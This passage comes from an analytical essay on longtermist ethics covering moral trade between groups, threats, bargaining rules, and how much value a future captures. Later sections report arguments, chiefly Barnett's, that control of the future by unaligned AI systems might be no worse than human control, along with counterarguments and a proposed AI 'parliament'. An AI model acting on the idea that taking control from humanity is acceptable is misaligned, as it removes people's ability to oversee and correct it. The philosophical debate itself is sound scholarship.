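Crawford's model shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose patient altruists begin as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.1 per decade, compared with 1 for everyone else. With no fanatics, they need about 460 years to become half the population. If people divided the galaxies after one century, in proportion to each group's size, the altruists would receive only 2.7%. Their caution could make this worse, since they would hesitate to make permanent decisions while less careful people went ahead.

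When a reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that values might change before patient people had time to prevail, Christiano agreed that they could, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance that people would handle this was above 50% but below 90%, because they want the same outcome and nobody has yet found an obstacle clearly too hard to overcome.

Delay is also risky. In the model with fanatics, the altruists would do best to settle matters near their peak of 20%, and waiting would leave them with almost nothing. But settling matters early might make their own mistakes permanent. Waiting helps most when people are likely to improve their views and no dangerous group is gaining influence.

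### The sample allocation as more people want the best use

Suppose the best use gets a growing share of the sample allocation, and the other three uses shrink in proportion. The table compares a heavy tail, in which everything else is worth a millionth as much as the best use, with the flat case, in which all the uses are worth nearly the same.

| Share going to the best use | Captured share, heavy tail | Captured share, nearly equal values |
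|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Under a heavy tail, the captured share increases fifty-fold, and the future just qualifies as mostly-great, when half of all resources go to the best use. With nearly equal values, the same change in what people want raises the share by only about 13%.

If the neglected workers' suffering is as bad as the best use is good, convergence can also change the future from bad to good. Under the heavy tail, the total is −0.08 when 1% of resources go to the best use, reaches zero at about 8.3%, and rises to 0.45 at 50%. People who had come to care that much about value would probably also stop the suffering, which would raise the total to 0.50.

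These figures assume that people who aim for the best use of their resources achieve it. Suppose people who agree on the right general principles own half of all resources, but only a tenth of that half belongs to people who also get the details right. If the rest of that half produces a thousandth as much value per unit of resources, the share of the possible value captured is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.05.

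## If a minority wants what is most valuable and can trade

People who want the best use of resources may never persuade everyone else, but they might not need to if they can trade for more resources. Most of the universe is far away, and many of its future owners may have no particular plans for it. In the sample allocation, the minority starts with 1% of all resources. How much more it could get by trading depends on what the owners of the other 99% want.

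### Trading with people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Without either changing their moral views, they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

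Even opponents can trade. In Ord's other example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both would rather see their combined $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their gifts cancel out. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. Each then values the two political gifts together as much as $500 for their own campaign, so each prefers the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

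The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping his promise, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Receipts, or a deposit that Paul would forfeit if he cheated, can help ensure that he keeps his promise, but contracts can't help her know what he would have done without the deal. Partly for that reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those of ordinary trade.

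Forethought is more hopeful about the distant future, when superintelligent advisers could write unbreakable contracts and find worthwhile deals at very little cost. People would still have to guess what the other side would have done without a deal. That guess matters a lot to someone paying an owner to treat digital workers better, but hardly at all to someone buying a galaxy, who owns it whatever the seller had planned.

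### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill imagines such a trade in *Afterwards*, the short story that closes *What We Owe the Future*. Humanity first agrees to leave alone any galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life naturally, which protects a third of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The twelve billion people on Earth divide the rest equally, so each gets about 1.1 galaxies. They then debate what is valuable, fail to agree, and trade.

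Three groups emerge. The largest, the Alliance, wants its members to be free to live as they like, whether they sculpt gas clouds or build new Earths. The Psychonauts are hedonists who upload their minds to computers. They care more about quantity than speed, so they trade for almost half of the most distant galaxies outside the reserves, even though reaching them will take billions of years. The Ecologists, the smallest group, stay on Earth and restore it.

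All three groups seem to get what they want, but a hedonist with a linear view should be less satisfied. Even if the Psychonauts had almost half of the galaxies outside the reserves, they would have less than a third of all reachable galaxies. Unless the Alliance also produces a great deal of pleasure, the future isn't mostly-great by the hedonist's standards.

Trade could make both sides better off, as a simpler case shows. Suppose environmentalists care only about preserving star systems with habitable planets, which are 1% of all systems, while hedonists can use any system equally well. The same proportion of each group's systems has habitable planets.

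| Situation | Share of possible value, environmentalists' view | Share of possible value, hedonists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns half, no trade | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each owns half, after trade | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Environmentalists own 90%, no trade | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Environmentalists own 90%, after trade | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.99 |

In the last row, the environmentalists want the hedonists' habitable systems, which make up only 0.1% of all systems, and have no use for their own barren systems, which make up 89.1%. They could give up all of their barren systems without losing anything they value. But they could also hold out for better terms, so the hedonists might gain almost nothing.

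The deal fails if the environmentalists want barren rock left untouched too. It may also fail if they care what the buyer will do, since someone who doesn't mind a galaxy being empty may strongly object to filling it with hedonium.

### What makes trade worthwhile

The groups in these examples can trade because they want different things from the same universe. Forethought lists several differences that would still matter in a very advanced civilisation. People may want different natural resources or prefer different places. For example, one group may be attached to our solar system while another is indifferent. Some will want their resources soon while others can wait, and some will accept the risk that a distant galaxy turns out to belong to aliens. They could trade claims based on all these differences before any ships leave. Disagreement about what will happen, a common reason for trade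 today, would become less important because investors with superintelligent advice would disagree less often.

In the most favorable case, most people are content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy. Each side then gets almost everything it could have had.

Trade can also help when two groups want the same resources, if one use of them satisfies both. For example, hedonists who care about bliss and objective list theorists who care about wisdom might agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good.

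Suppose each side values its own favorite use of resources at 1 per unit and the other side's at 0, and both sides' values are linear in resources. A unit of the hybrid is worth h₁ to the majority and h₂ to the minority. The minority gives the majority one unit of resources, and in return the majority switches t units from its favorite use to the hybrid.

- The majority gains 1 and loses t(1 − h₁), so it benefits if t is below 1/(1 − h₁).
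- The minority loses 1 and gains t × h₂, so it benefits if t is above 1/h₂.

Some value of t satisfies both conditions only if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. If the hybrid is worth 0.3 to each side, they can't make a deal. If it is worth 0.99 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority, a minority with 1% of resources could give resources to the majority in exchange for the majority switching all of its 99% to the hybrid. The minority would then get 0.495 of the value it wanted instead of 0.01.

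If value is heavy-tailed, a hybrid is unlikely to be close to the best on two linear views, since few things are close to the best on even one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even a nearly perfect hybrid can only double the value for two groups with equal resources, since each could already use its half as it wished. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that a hundred such groups all considered close to the best.

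Similar views don't necessarily make trade easier. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Hedonists who disagree about which computations produce pleasure may be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

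### How 1% could become 10%

Trade should therefore move distant galaxies from people who soon have enough to people who always want more. The altruists will have to share those galaxies with others who always want more, including people who want endless copies of themselves or shrines in their own honour.

Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people overall. If altruists are 1% of everyone, they are then about 10% of the people whose wants never run out, which implies that this group is about 10% of all people. If everyone starts with an equal share of distant resources and the 90% outside the group sell nearly all of theirs, the altruists end up with about a tenth of the total.

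The tenfold gain comes entirely from the guess that only one person in ten has limitless wants. Forethought warns that the proportion could be much higher, because reflection and great wealth may give more people such wants. The table keeps the altruists at 1% of the population and varies the share of people with limitless wants.

| People whose wants never run out | Altruists' share after trade |
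|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

The altruists also have to agree with each other. If they split evenly among ten incompatible ideas of the best use, each idea gets 1% of the resources in the second row, so the gain from trade only offsets the loss from disagreement.

If they do agree, and their share of the sample allocation rises from 1% to 10%, the captured share under a heavy tail also rises tenfold, to 0.10. That is still far from a mostly-great future.

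The minority could also spend some of its resources on preventing harm. Suppose again that the neglected workers' suffering is as bad as the best use of resources is good, and that 10% more resources would end it. Their owners don't care either way and will accept the improvement if someone else provides the extra resources.

| Altruists' share | Total if nobody pays | Total if the altruists pay |
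|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.08 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the altruists spend nine tenths of what they own and have almost nothing left for the best use, but the future goes from clearly bad to slightly good. This may be the most valuable trade open to a small minority, because it improves the future so much with so few resources. But it depends on the owners charging only what the improvement costs. In the second row, ending the suffering is worth ten times as much to the altruists as it costs, and an owner who knew that could charge more.

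### Goods that many people value a little

Trade between linear views is limited if each group wants something the others consider worthless. But people might share a weak preference for the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Everyone values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good such as happy civilisations, and doesn't value anyone else's simulations. If each person acts alone, they get 1,000 units of value from their own galaxy. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million units, because they value it in everyone's galaxies.

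A thousandfold gain like this would be far larger than anything two groups could get from a hybrid. But each person would do better still by keeping their own simulations while the others switched. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people. Forethought thinks it would be surprisingly hard to replace taxes with voluntary contracts, even with advanced technology. For example, people might alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to contribute.

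Whether this makes the future better depends on which values people share. If everyone gives some weight to the best use of resources, a tax could bring the captured share close to 1. If the shared good is instead human-like lives worth a millionth as much, the same tax could also take the minority's 1%, and the captured share would fall from 0.01 to a millionth.

People may not choose the most widely shared good, either. Forethought considers a nationalist who values the good of the nation at 0.01 per unit and the universally shared good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists raises the first value to 10 million, while cooperating with all ten billion people raises the second to only 1 million, so the nationalist will prefer to cooperate with the smaller group. People also might not respond to such bargains at all. Donors today rarely give a much larger share of their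 income after learning that charities achieve more than they thought.

### A lower bound from trade

Defenders of moral power laws can use trade to set a minimum for the value of the future. Let p be the chance that people reach an ideal system of trade and cooperation, and s the share of resources that people aiming at the best use would hold under it. Then:

expected captured share ≥ p × s

If p is 20% and s is 10%, the expected share is at least 0.02, far above 10⁻²⁰.

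But the inequality holds only if the rest of the future has a value of at least zero. Suppose the digital workers suffer as in the last example. With ideal trade, the altruists pay to prevent the suffering, and the total is 0.09. Without trade, they keep their original 1% but can't arrange the payment, so the total is −0.08. The expected value is then 0.2 × 0.09 − 0.8 × 0.08, or about −0.05, which is well below the inequality's minimum of 0.02. To get a valid minimum, we have to subtract the expected harm from p × s, and we know much less about that harm than we might think from the formula.

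### Threats

The ability to trade can itself lead to harm. Forethought illustrates how threats differ from trade with the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Bob might pay Alice to treat her animals well. But Alice might also threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

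Trades can be hard to tell apart from threats. An owner who neglects digital workers to save money and accepts payment to stop is trading, but one who makes them suffer in order to attract the payment is closer to making a threat. The difference lies in what the owner would have done without the prospect of payment, which contracts can't establish. Ord recognises that someone might start eating meat to get others to pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, since people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That answer works less well for threats, because someone can carry out a threat even if nobody has offered anything.

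Laws against extortion would help, but current laws mostly cover threats of crimes and other recognised harms. Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats to destroy value, or that such a system would last. It also notes that there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats could make them more likely.

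A threat that nobody carries out can still transfer resources from people who care about others to people who don't. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they gained by trade.

Carrying out threats is worse than neglect, which harms its victims by accident, because someone making a threat chooses whatever the target most wants to prevent. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest goes to the best use. If the worst use is as bad as the best is good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If it is a hundred times as bad, the total is −0.01. In the sample allocation after trade, where only 10% goes to the best use, the worst use would need to be only about ten times as bad to cancel all the good.

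Forethought's conclusions about whether trade is likely to produce a mostly-great future depend heavily on threats. "Some threats" means that people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats.

| Moral view | Some threats | No threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, joint aggregation, bads count about as much as goods | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, joint aggregation, bads count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
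| Upper limit, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads count about as much as goods | Uncertain | Unlikely unless other views want compatible things |
| Linear, bads count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third row seems to overstate the value of a future without threats. Preventing threats would remove the deliberate harm but not the harm from neglect. With a low limit and separate aggregation, a star system of neglected workers lowers the score as much as a star system of victims of threats.

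### Who takes part in the bargain

If very few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the correct moral view. Suppose the powerful are a random sample of a population in which 10% have limitless wants, including 1% who want the best use of resources. Those with limitless wants buy everything from the others. If there are k powerful people, the expected share of resources put to the best use is 10% × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

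| People in power | Expected share for the best use | Chance that none of them wants it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 90% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.004% |

A few dozen people would be enough to get nearly all of the expected gain, but with fifty people the best use still has a 61% chance of getting nothing. Real rulers also won't be a random sample, because people who fight their way to power probably include fewer altruists than the population they rule.

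Shared goods may need far more people to support them. Forethought models ten billion people with $100 trillion between them. Each person gets √x units of value from x dollars of basic goods, 0.025 units from each dollar spent on simulations of themselves, and 5 × 10⁻¹² units from each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
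| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, ten billion dollars go to the shared good for each dollar a person contributes, so that dollar is worth 0.05 to them instead of 5 × 10⁻¹². With fewer than five billion participants, it would be worth less than 0.025, and they would all go back to simulating themselves. This threshold comes from invented preferences. With other preferences, a single ruler can do better than a crowd, because one person runs out of selfish wants sooner than ten billion people do.

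A ruler might also cooperate with distant strangers. On one theory of rational choice, your decision is evidence about what similar decision-makers elsewhere will do, even if you can never contact them. A ruler who accepted this theory might fund the shared good, expecting many rulers in other parts of the universe to do the same. Forethought takes this idea seriously, but the idea depends on a disputed theory of choice and on guesses about beings nobody has observed.

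### How they decide

Even when power is widespread, the rules for using it can prevent trade. A majority could ban the best use or outvote the minority on everything. Under a heavy tail, that would eliminate both the minority's original holding and the gains from trade. If a lottery decides, with each group's chance proportional to its size, the minority has a 1% chance of getting everything. On a linear view, that is as good as a guaranteed 1%, but dividing the resources also lets the minority trade its 1% up to 10%.

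People can also trade votes. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who supports several government bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. A small group could protect the best use in the same way if it had votes that others needed. But Forethought points out that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to their side. Such voters may refuse a deal that would get them more of what they want.

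Different bargaining rules also favor different groups. The Nash rule chooses the deal that maximizes the product of each side's gain over having no deal. When environmentalists owned 90% of the star systems, it would have given the hedonists 0.99, because the environmentalists lost nothing by selling their barren systems. Forethought notes that the result can also depend on timing. People who still want ordinary luxuries can get most of what they want without any galaxies. If they become rich before bargaining and then find they want ever more galaxies for themselves, the minority will have much less to gain from bargaining with them.

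People with different moral views could also bargain over conduct instead of over galaxies. Suppose two groups bargain before knowing who will be powerful. One mainly wants each person to avoid lying and stealing, and the other cares about people's total effects on the world. If influence follows a lognormal distribution, the least influential 75% of people might account for only about 38% of those effects. Giving both groups an equal say over everyone would get each group half of what it wants. If the first group's view guides the bottom 75% and the second's guides the top 25%, the first group gets 75% of what it wants and the second gets 62%.

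That would have the people with the most power to shape the galaxies follow the view that gives the most weight to the result. It would also exempt them from the rules everyone else follows, based on an agreement nobody actually made.

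## If AI systems or other beings direct the future instead

If AI systems took control from humanity, or humanity died out and another civilisation settled the same galaxies, the loss would be the value of the human-directed future minus the value of whatever replaced it. That loss depends on how closely what people want matches what is valuable. If the replacement is worth nothing, the loss in the sample allocation is 0.785 when most of what people want is about equally valuable, but only 0.01 under a heavy tail. If people are expected to capture only 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value, the expected loss is almost nothing, and even a tiny chance that the replacement did well would make it better in expectation. These figures leave out the harm to people alive at the time, which may be reason enough to prevent such a change.

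### Why AI direction might be no worse

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asks whether a total utilitarian has any reason to prefer human control to control by unaligned AIs, meaning AI systems that do not share human preferences. A total utilitarian cares whether beings are happy, or get what they want, but not whether they are human. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation.

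The value of that civilisation may depend on whether its members are conscious. Barnett argues that even an unaligned AI that turned everything into paperclips, a common picture of a worthless future, might enjoy making them, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet the last ancestor they shared with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

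The octopus is weak evidence about whether computers could be conscious, since it is an animal with nerves and a body to protect. A hedonist also cares about how much pleasure a future contains, not just whether anything in it is conscious. If the paperclip maker feels a faint satisfaction while most of its resources go into steel, its future could contain conscious experience but very little of the possible value.

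Barnett also doubts that people would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians, and most want nature left alone, even though data centres on protected land might support immense numbers of conscious minds. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals. He expects people to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the machines serving them or other AIs were conscious would then depend on whether conscious machines were cheaper than unconscious ones. Since developers train AI systems largely on human data, he thinks even unaligned ones will share many of our moral concepts and might care more about total wellbeing than we do.

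He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral. He still supports useful alignment work for the sake of people alive today. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls the preference for human over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial perspective. Barnett would grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values.

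### What human control adds

One reader of Barnett's post objected that most of the value will come from deliberate attempts to create it, not from side effects of economic activity. The reader argued that selfishness would reduce the value of both futures, so the comparison should focus on the altruistic minority in each. Barnett answered that pleasure an AI gives itself is worth as much as pleasure it gives to others. That is true on his view, but ten billion people pursuing their own pleasure would use the galaxies' resources very inefficiently.

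Another reader used a simple model to explain why replacing the people in charge is risky for anyone who already has values. The model assumes a million possible moral outlooks, all built from familiar human concepts. People hold a thousand of them, including yours, and each has the same number of adherents, so a human-directed future gives your outlook a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI holds a random selection from the million, so the expected weight on your outlook is one in a million, however many the AI holds.

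The factor of a thousand depends on the selection being random. If there is a 10% chance that training on human data gives the AI the same mix of outlooks as people, the expected weight on your outlook rises to about one in ten thousand, and human direction is only ten times better. Barnett also pointed out that later human generations replace the values of earlier ones, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural idea 500 years ago. The reader was less worried about that, because he shares much more background with future people than with AI systems.

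People who keep control can also give it away later, and the first reader noted that they could always create AIs with the values they wanted. If Barnett is right about how little people care for total wellbeing, it would make sense to persuade humanity to entrust most resources to a carefully designed successor. Suppose people would put 1% of resources to the best use, an unaligned AI would put 2%, and a designed successor would put 50%. Human control then does better on average if the chance of a handover to the successor is above about 2%, because 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.02 is roughly 0.02. But people who care so little about the best use may never build the successor.

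### Whether evolution discredits human preferences

Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was valuable. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine whether this makes human preferences a bad target for AI. They compare an evolved value to a belief produced by a pill. Someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that they took a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it.

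Some arguments of this kind are meant to discredit particular attitudes, such as egoism, the desire for retribution or the tendency to favor our own species. The conclusion of the most ambitious version is that all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If that were true, nobody could know what to align AI with, since choosing replacement values would require a value judgment. Dale and Saad think the arguments against all values are arguably the least plausible. But an argument can reasonably lower our confidence in a value even if it is unsound.

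Evolution could have given us mistaken values even if antirealists are right that value depends on human attitudes. If value depends on what people would want after reflection, their present attitudes can be wrong. In one example, a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but the belief wouldn't survive reflection on its evolutionary origin. If value depends only on present attitudes, then evolution created our values and couldn't have led us away from the right ones, just as a society can't be wrong about its own etiquette.

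None of this shows that AI systems would choose better. Training may not track value any more reliably than evolution does, and training on human data could pass on our mistakes. Dale and Saad expect that AI systems able to follow these arguments might use them to question their own values, which imperfect humans helped choose. The narrower arguments are more useful. If people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, they could correct the bias and treat neglected digital workers better without giving up control.

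Dale and Saad want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments. An AI that wrongly abandons a sound value could cause a permanent catastrophe, but people may be able to correct an AI that keeps a mistaken value. They propose that AIs with very different outlooks form a parliament, which would act only when most or all members agree.

For example, they suggest tuning three copies of the language model GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a defender of common-sense morality, and a deontologist, who judges acts by more than their consequences. Researchers would show the models invented evidence that our belief that premature death is bad is merely a product of evolution, then have them vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

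This arrangement is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing is often unsafe in combat or on a highway. It might also be unsafe in space, where someone else could permanently claim the galaxies if a parliament couldn't agree.

### Who would come to agree with whom

Forethought considers three possibilities for what would happen if different beings could reflect under good conditions:

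- No convergence: beings with different preferences almost never come to agree on what is good and pursue it.
- Human-only convergence: people generally come to agree with each other, but AIs and aliens generally don't agree with people.
- Broad convergence: a fairly high proportion of people, AIs and aliens come to agree.

The case for keeping people in charge would be strongest if humans, but not AI systems, would converge on similar values after reflection. If AI systems would converge on those values too, they might do nearly as well as people, provided they reflected and acted on their conclusions. If even humans would not converge, neither people nor AI systems would produce much of what any one person values.

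Forethought finds human-only convergence less plausible than the other two possibilities, though many people believe in it. If a mostly-great future is a very narrow target, the preferences that humans share aren't specific enough to lead them all to it. Something about the world would have to lead them to the same view. The arguments for that view might be much stronger than those for any other, or anyone who had a good experience might be able to tell that it was good. But either of these should also influence AIs and aliens.

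The reasoning is more convincing when agreement comes from arguments than when it comes from experiences. An AI without feelings could follow an argument but couldn't learn that pleasure is good by feeling it. Agreement might therefore extend only to beings with minds somewhat like ours. Shared human preferences may also be specific enough if the target is wide, as in the flat case.

Even an unlikely possibility can account for much of the expected loss. If human-only convergence has a 10% probability, and losing human control would then eliminate half of the possible value, the expected loss is 0.05 of the possible value, five times what the sample allocation captures under a heavy tail.

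### Whether to seek power for yourself

If nobody else will come to share your values, the best way to promote them might be to gain as much power as possible. Forethought rejects this strategy. It recommends acting mainly as if broad convergence were true, chiefly because a person can achieve more if it is. It does not claim that broad convergence is more likely than no convergence.

If you have a billionth of all power and there is no convergence, the future is on track to be worth 10⁻⁸ of what it would be worth if you had all the power. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might increase your power a hundredfold and raise that value to 10⁻⁶.

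Under broad convergence, suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the captured share is 10%, as in MacAskill's earlier example. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, which equals the gain from seeking power. Raising the captured share by one in a million adds slightly less, 0.8 × 10⁻⁶. Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to either could achieve a larger increase. The survival figure isn't absurd, because if 20,000 dedicated people could together remove the whole 20% risk, each would contribute one in 100,000 on average.

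Assuming that value grows in proportion to your power may overstate the value of seeking power. In the example, the future is initially worth ten times your share of power. If nine tenths of that value comes from things other people will do anyway, increasing your power a hundredfold adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the future's value.

But the result is different for someone who is already powerful. By the same arithmetic, a person with a millionth of all power who increased it a hundredfold would gain about 0.001. To match that under broad convergence, they would have to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Forethought allows for an exception if someone can enormously multiply their power, and the people best placed to do so are the ones whose ambitions are most dangerous. But they could also do more than most people to improve the chance of survival, and there are other objections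 to seizing power.

The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. If no convergence were ten times as likely as broad convergence, the achievable gain under broad convergence would have to be ten times as large to compensate. MacAskill has another, more personal reason for giving less weight to no convergence. He thinks his own values after reflection would probably be closer to common sense in such a world, and less concerned with what happens on a cosmic scale. Forethought calls this reason much more debatable.

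### If others would settle the same space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humanity died out, another species on Earth might develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. A misaligned AI that wiped out humanity would probably settle it too.

Let H be the value of a future directed by humans, A the value of one directed by a replacement, such as AI systems, and p the chance that a replacement settles the same space if humanity dies out. Humanity's survival is then worth H − pA. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a replacement would probably be worse by our standards, because what we would want after reflection depends partly on human culture and brains. They imagine Ana, who expects human settlement of space to be bad, and Chris, who expects it to be good. The values below are invented, with p set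 at 60%.

| Person | H | A | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Chris, if the replacement is less good | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Chris, if the replacement is bad | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Ana would have preferred an empty universe, but the possibility that other beings would replace humanity gives her a reason to want humanity to survive. Chris may value survival more or less than before, depending on what the replacement is like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think this possibility should change pessimists' views more than optimists'.

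Ana's change of mind depends on the replacement being worse than humanity. If she fears a human future because people would spread animals and digital workers that suffer, she may prefer a replacement that fills space with machines that feel nothing. In that case A is 0, and survival is still worth −0.10 to her. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that a misaligned AI would create many digital minds as tools and ignore their welfare, but people might do the same.

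Broad convergence would also weaken the case for expecting a worse replacement. If aliens did as well as people, A would equal H, and survival would be worth only 0.04 to Chris. All of that value would come from the 40% chance that nobody else would use the space.

### One ratio under a heavy tail

If the best use of resources is worth vastly more than everything else, and nothing is worse than nothing, comparing two directors requires only one ratio:

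value under AI direction / value under human direction ≈ a/h

Here a and h are the expected shares of resources that AI systems and people would put to the best use. In the sample allocation, h is 1%, so AI systems would do better in expectation if a were above 1%. An AI with a single goal might put everything into one thing, in which case a is the chance that this thing is the best use. If that chance is one in a thousand, a/h is 0.1, and people would do ten times better in expectation. If it is one in twenty, the AI would do five times better in expectation, even though it would probably create almost nothing of value.

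The ratio can give the wrong answer if some uses of resources cause suffering. The next table assumes that a unit of resources does as much harm when it causes suffering as it does good when put to the best use, and that all other uses are worth approximately nothing.

| Who directs the future | Share to the best use | Share causing suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, if digital workers feel nothing | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
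| People, if digital workers suffer | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |
| AI that builds only unfeeling machines | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| AI that runs no suffering minds | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| AI that runs many suffering minds | 5% | 20% | −0.15 |

The AI in the last row puts five times as much into the best use as people do, yet its future is the worst of the five. The AI that builds only unfeeling machines creates nothing of value, but its future is better than a human one in which the workers suffer. If altruists paid to end that suffering, as in the earlier example of trade, the human future would be worth 0.001, again slightly better than the future with only unfeeling machines.

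## If we do not know which of these is right

The sample allocation captures 0.785 of the possible value if most of what people want is about equally valuable, but only 0.01 if the best use is worth a million times as much as anything else. When we don't know which case holds, we usually weight each share by the probability of its case and add the results. With even odds, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.785 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.40. If the first case has only a 10% chance, the expected share is still about 0.09, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the first case.

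The method works well for uncertainty about facts, such as how many people will want the best use. It is harder to justify for uncertainty about what is valuable. Each captured share is a fraction of the value of the best feasible future according to a particular moral view, so averaging the shares treats those best futures as equally important.

### Why the average depends on the stakes

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem by assigning a probability of one third to each of three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no limits. On the second, it has both an upper and a lower limit. On the third, it has only an upper limit, so a bad future can always get worse.

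| Future | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. A guarantee of it would then be as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, slightly more than their own figures imply.)

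But we get 0.53 only because we gave the best feasible future a value of 1 in every column. A moral view ranks gambles, and multiplying all its values by the same positive number doesn't change that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how the view's units compare with those of another view. If we multiply the first column by 10,000, the average value of the best feasible future rises to 3,334, while that of common-sense utopia rises only to 0.87. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.00026 of the best feasible future instead of 0.53.

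The same problem affects the sample allocation. We got an expected share of 0.40 by treating the best use as equally valuable in both cases. If we instead treat human-like lives as equally valuable in both, the best use is vastly more valuable when the tail is heavy, so that case accounts for nearly all the value at stake. With even odds, the expected value of the sample allocation is then only 1% of that of the best feasible future. It is still about 1% if the heavy tail has a probability of 10%.

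Keeping the value of human-like lives fixed seems natural for a hedonist who knows what ordinary happiness is like but not how much better bliss could be. It is less natural for someone choosing between hedonism and an objective list theory, because there may be nothing that has the same value under both.

### Three ways to compare moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options under several ways of setting the stakes. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. In the calculations below, eutopia has the value of the best feasible future and dystopia has the value of the worst.

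The simplest method is to treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on all three views. The safety-focused option then averages 0.53, and the upside-focused option averages −333. Nearly all the difference comes from the third view, on which a 10% chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because the weight it gives each view depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we keep the value of that future at 1, the value of saving a given number of lives on that view falls to less than a billionth of what it was. It would be absurd for this discovery to leave the unlimited view with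 almost no weight in ordinary decisions.

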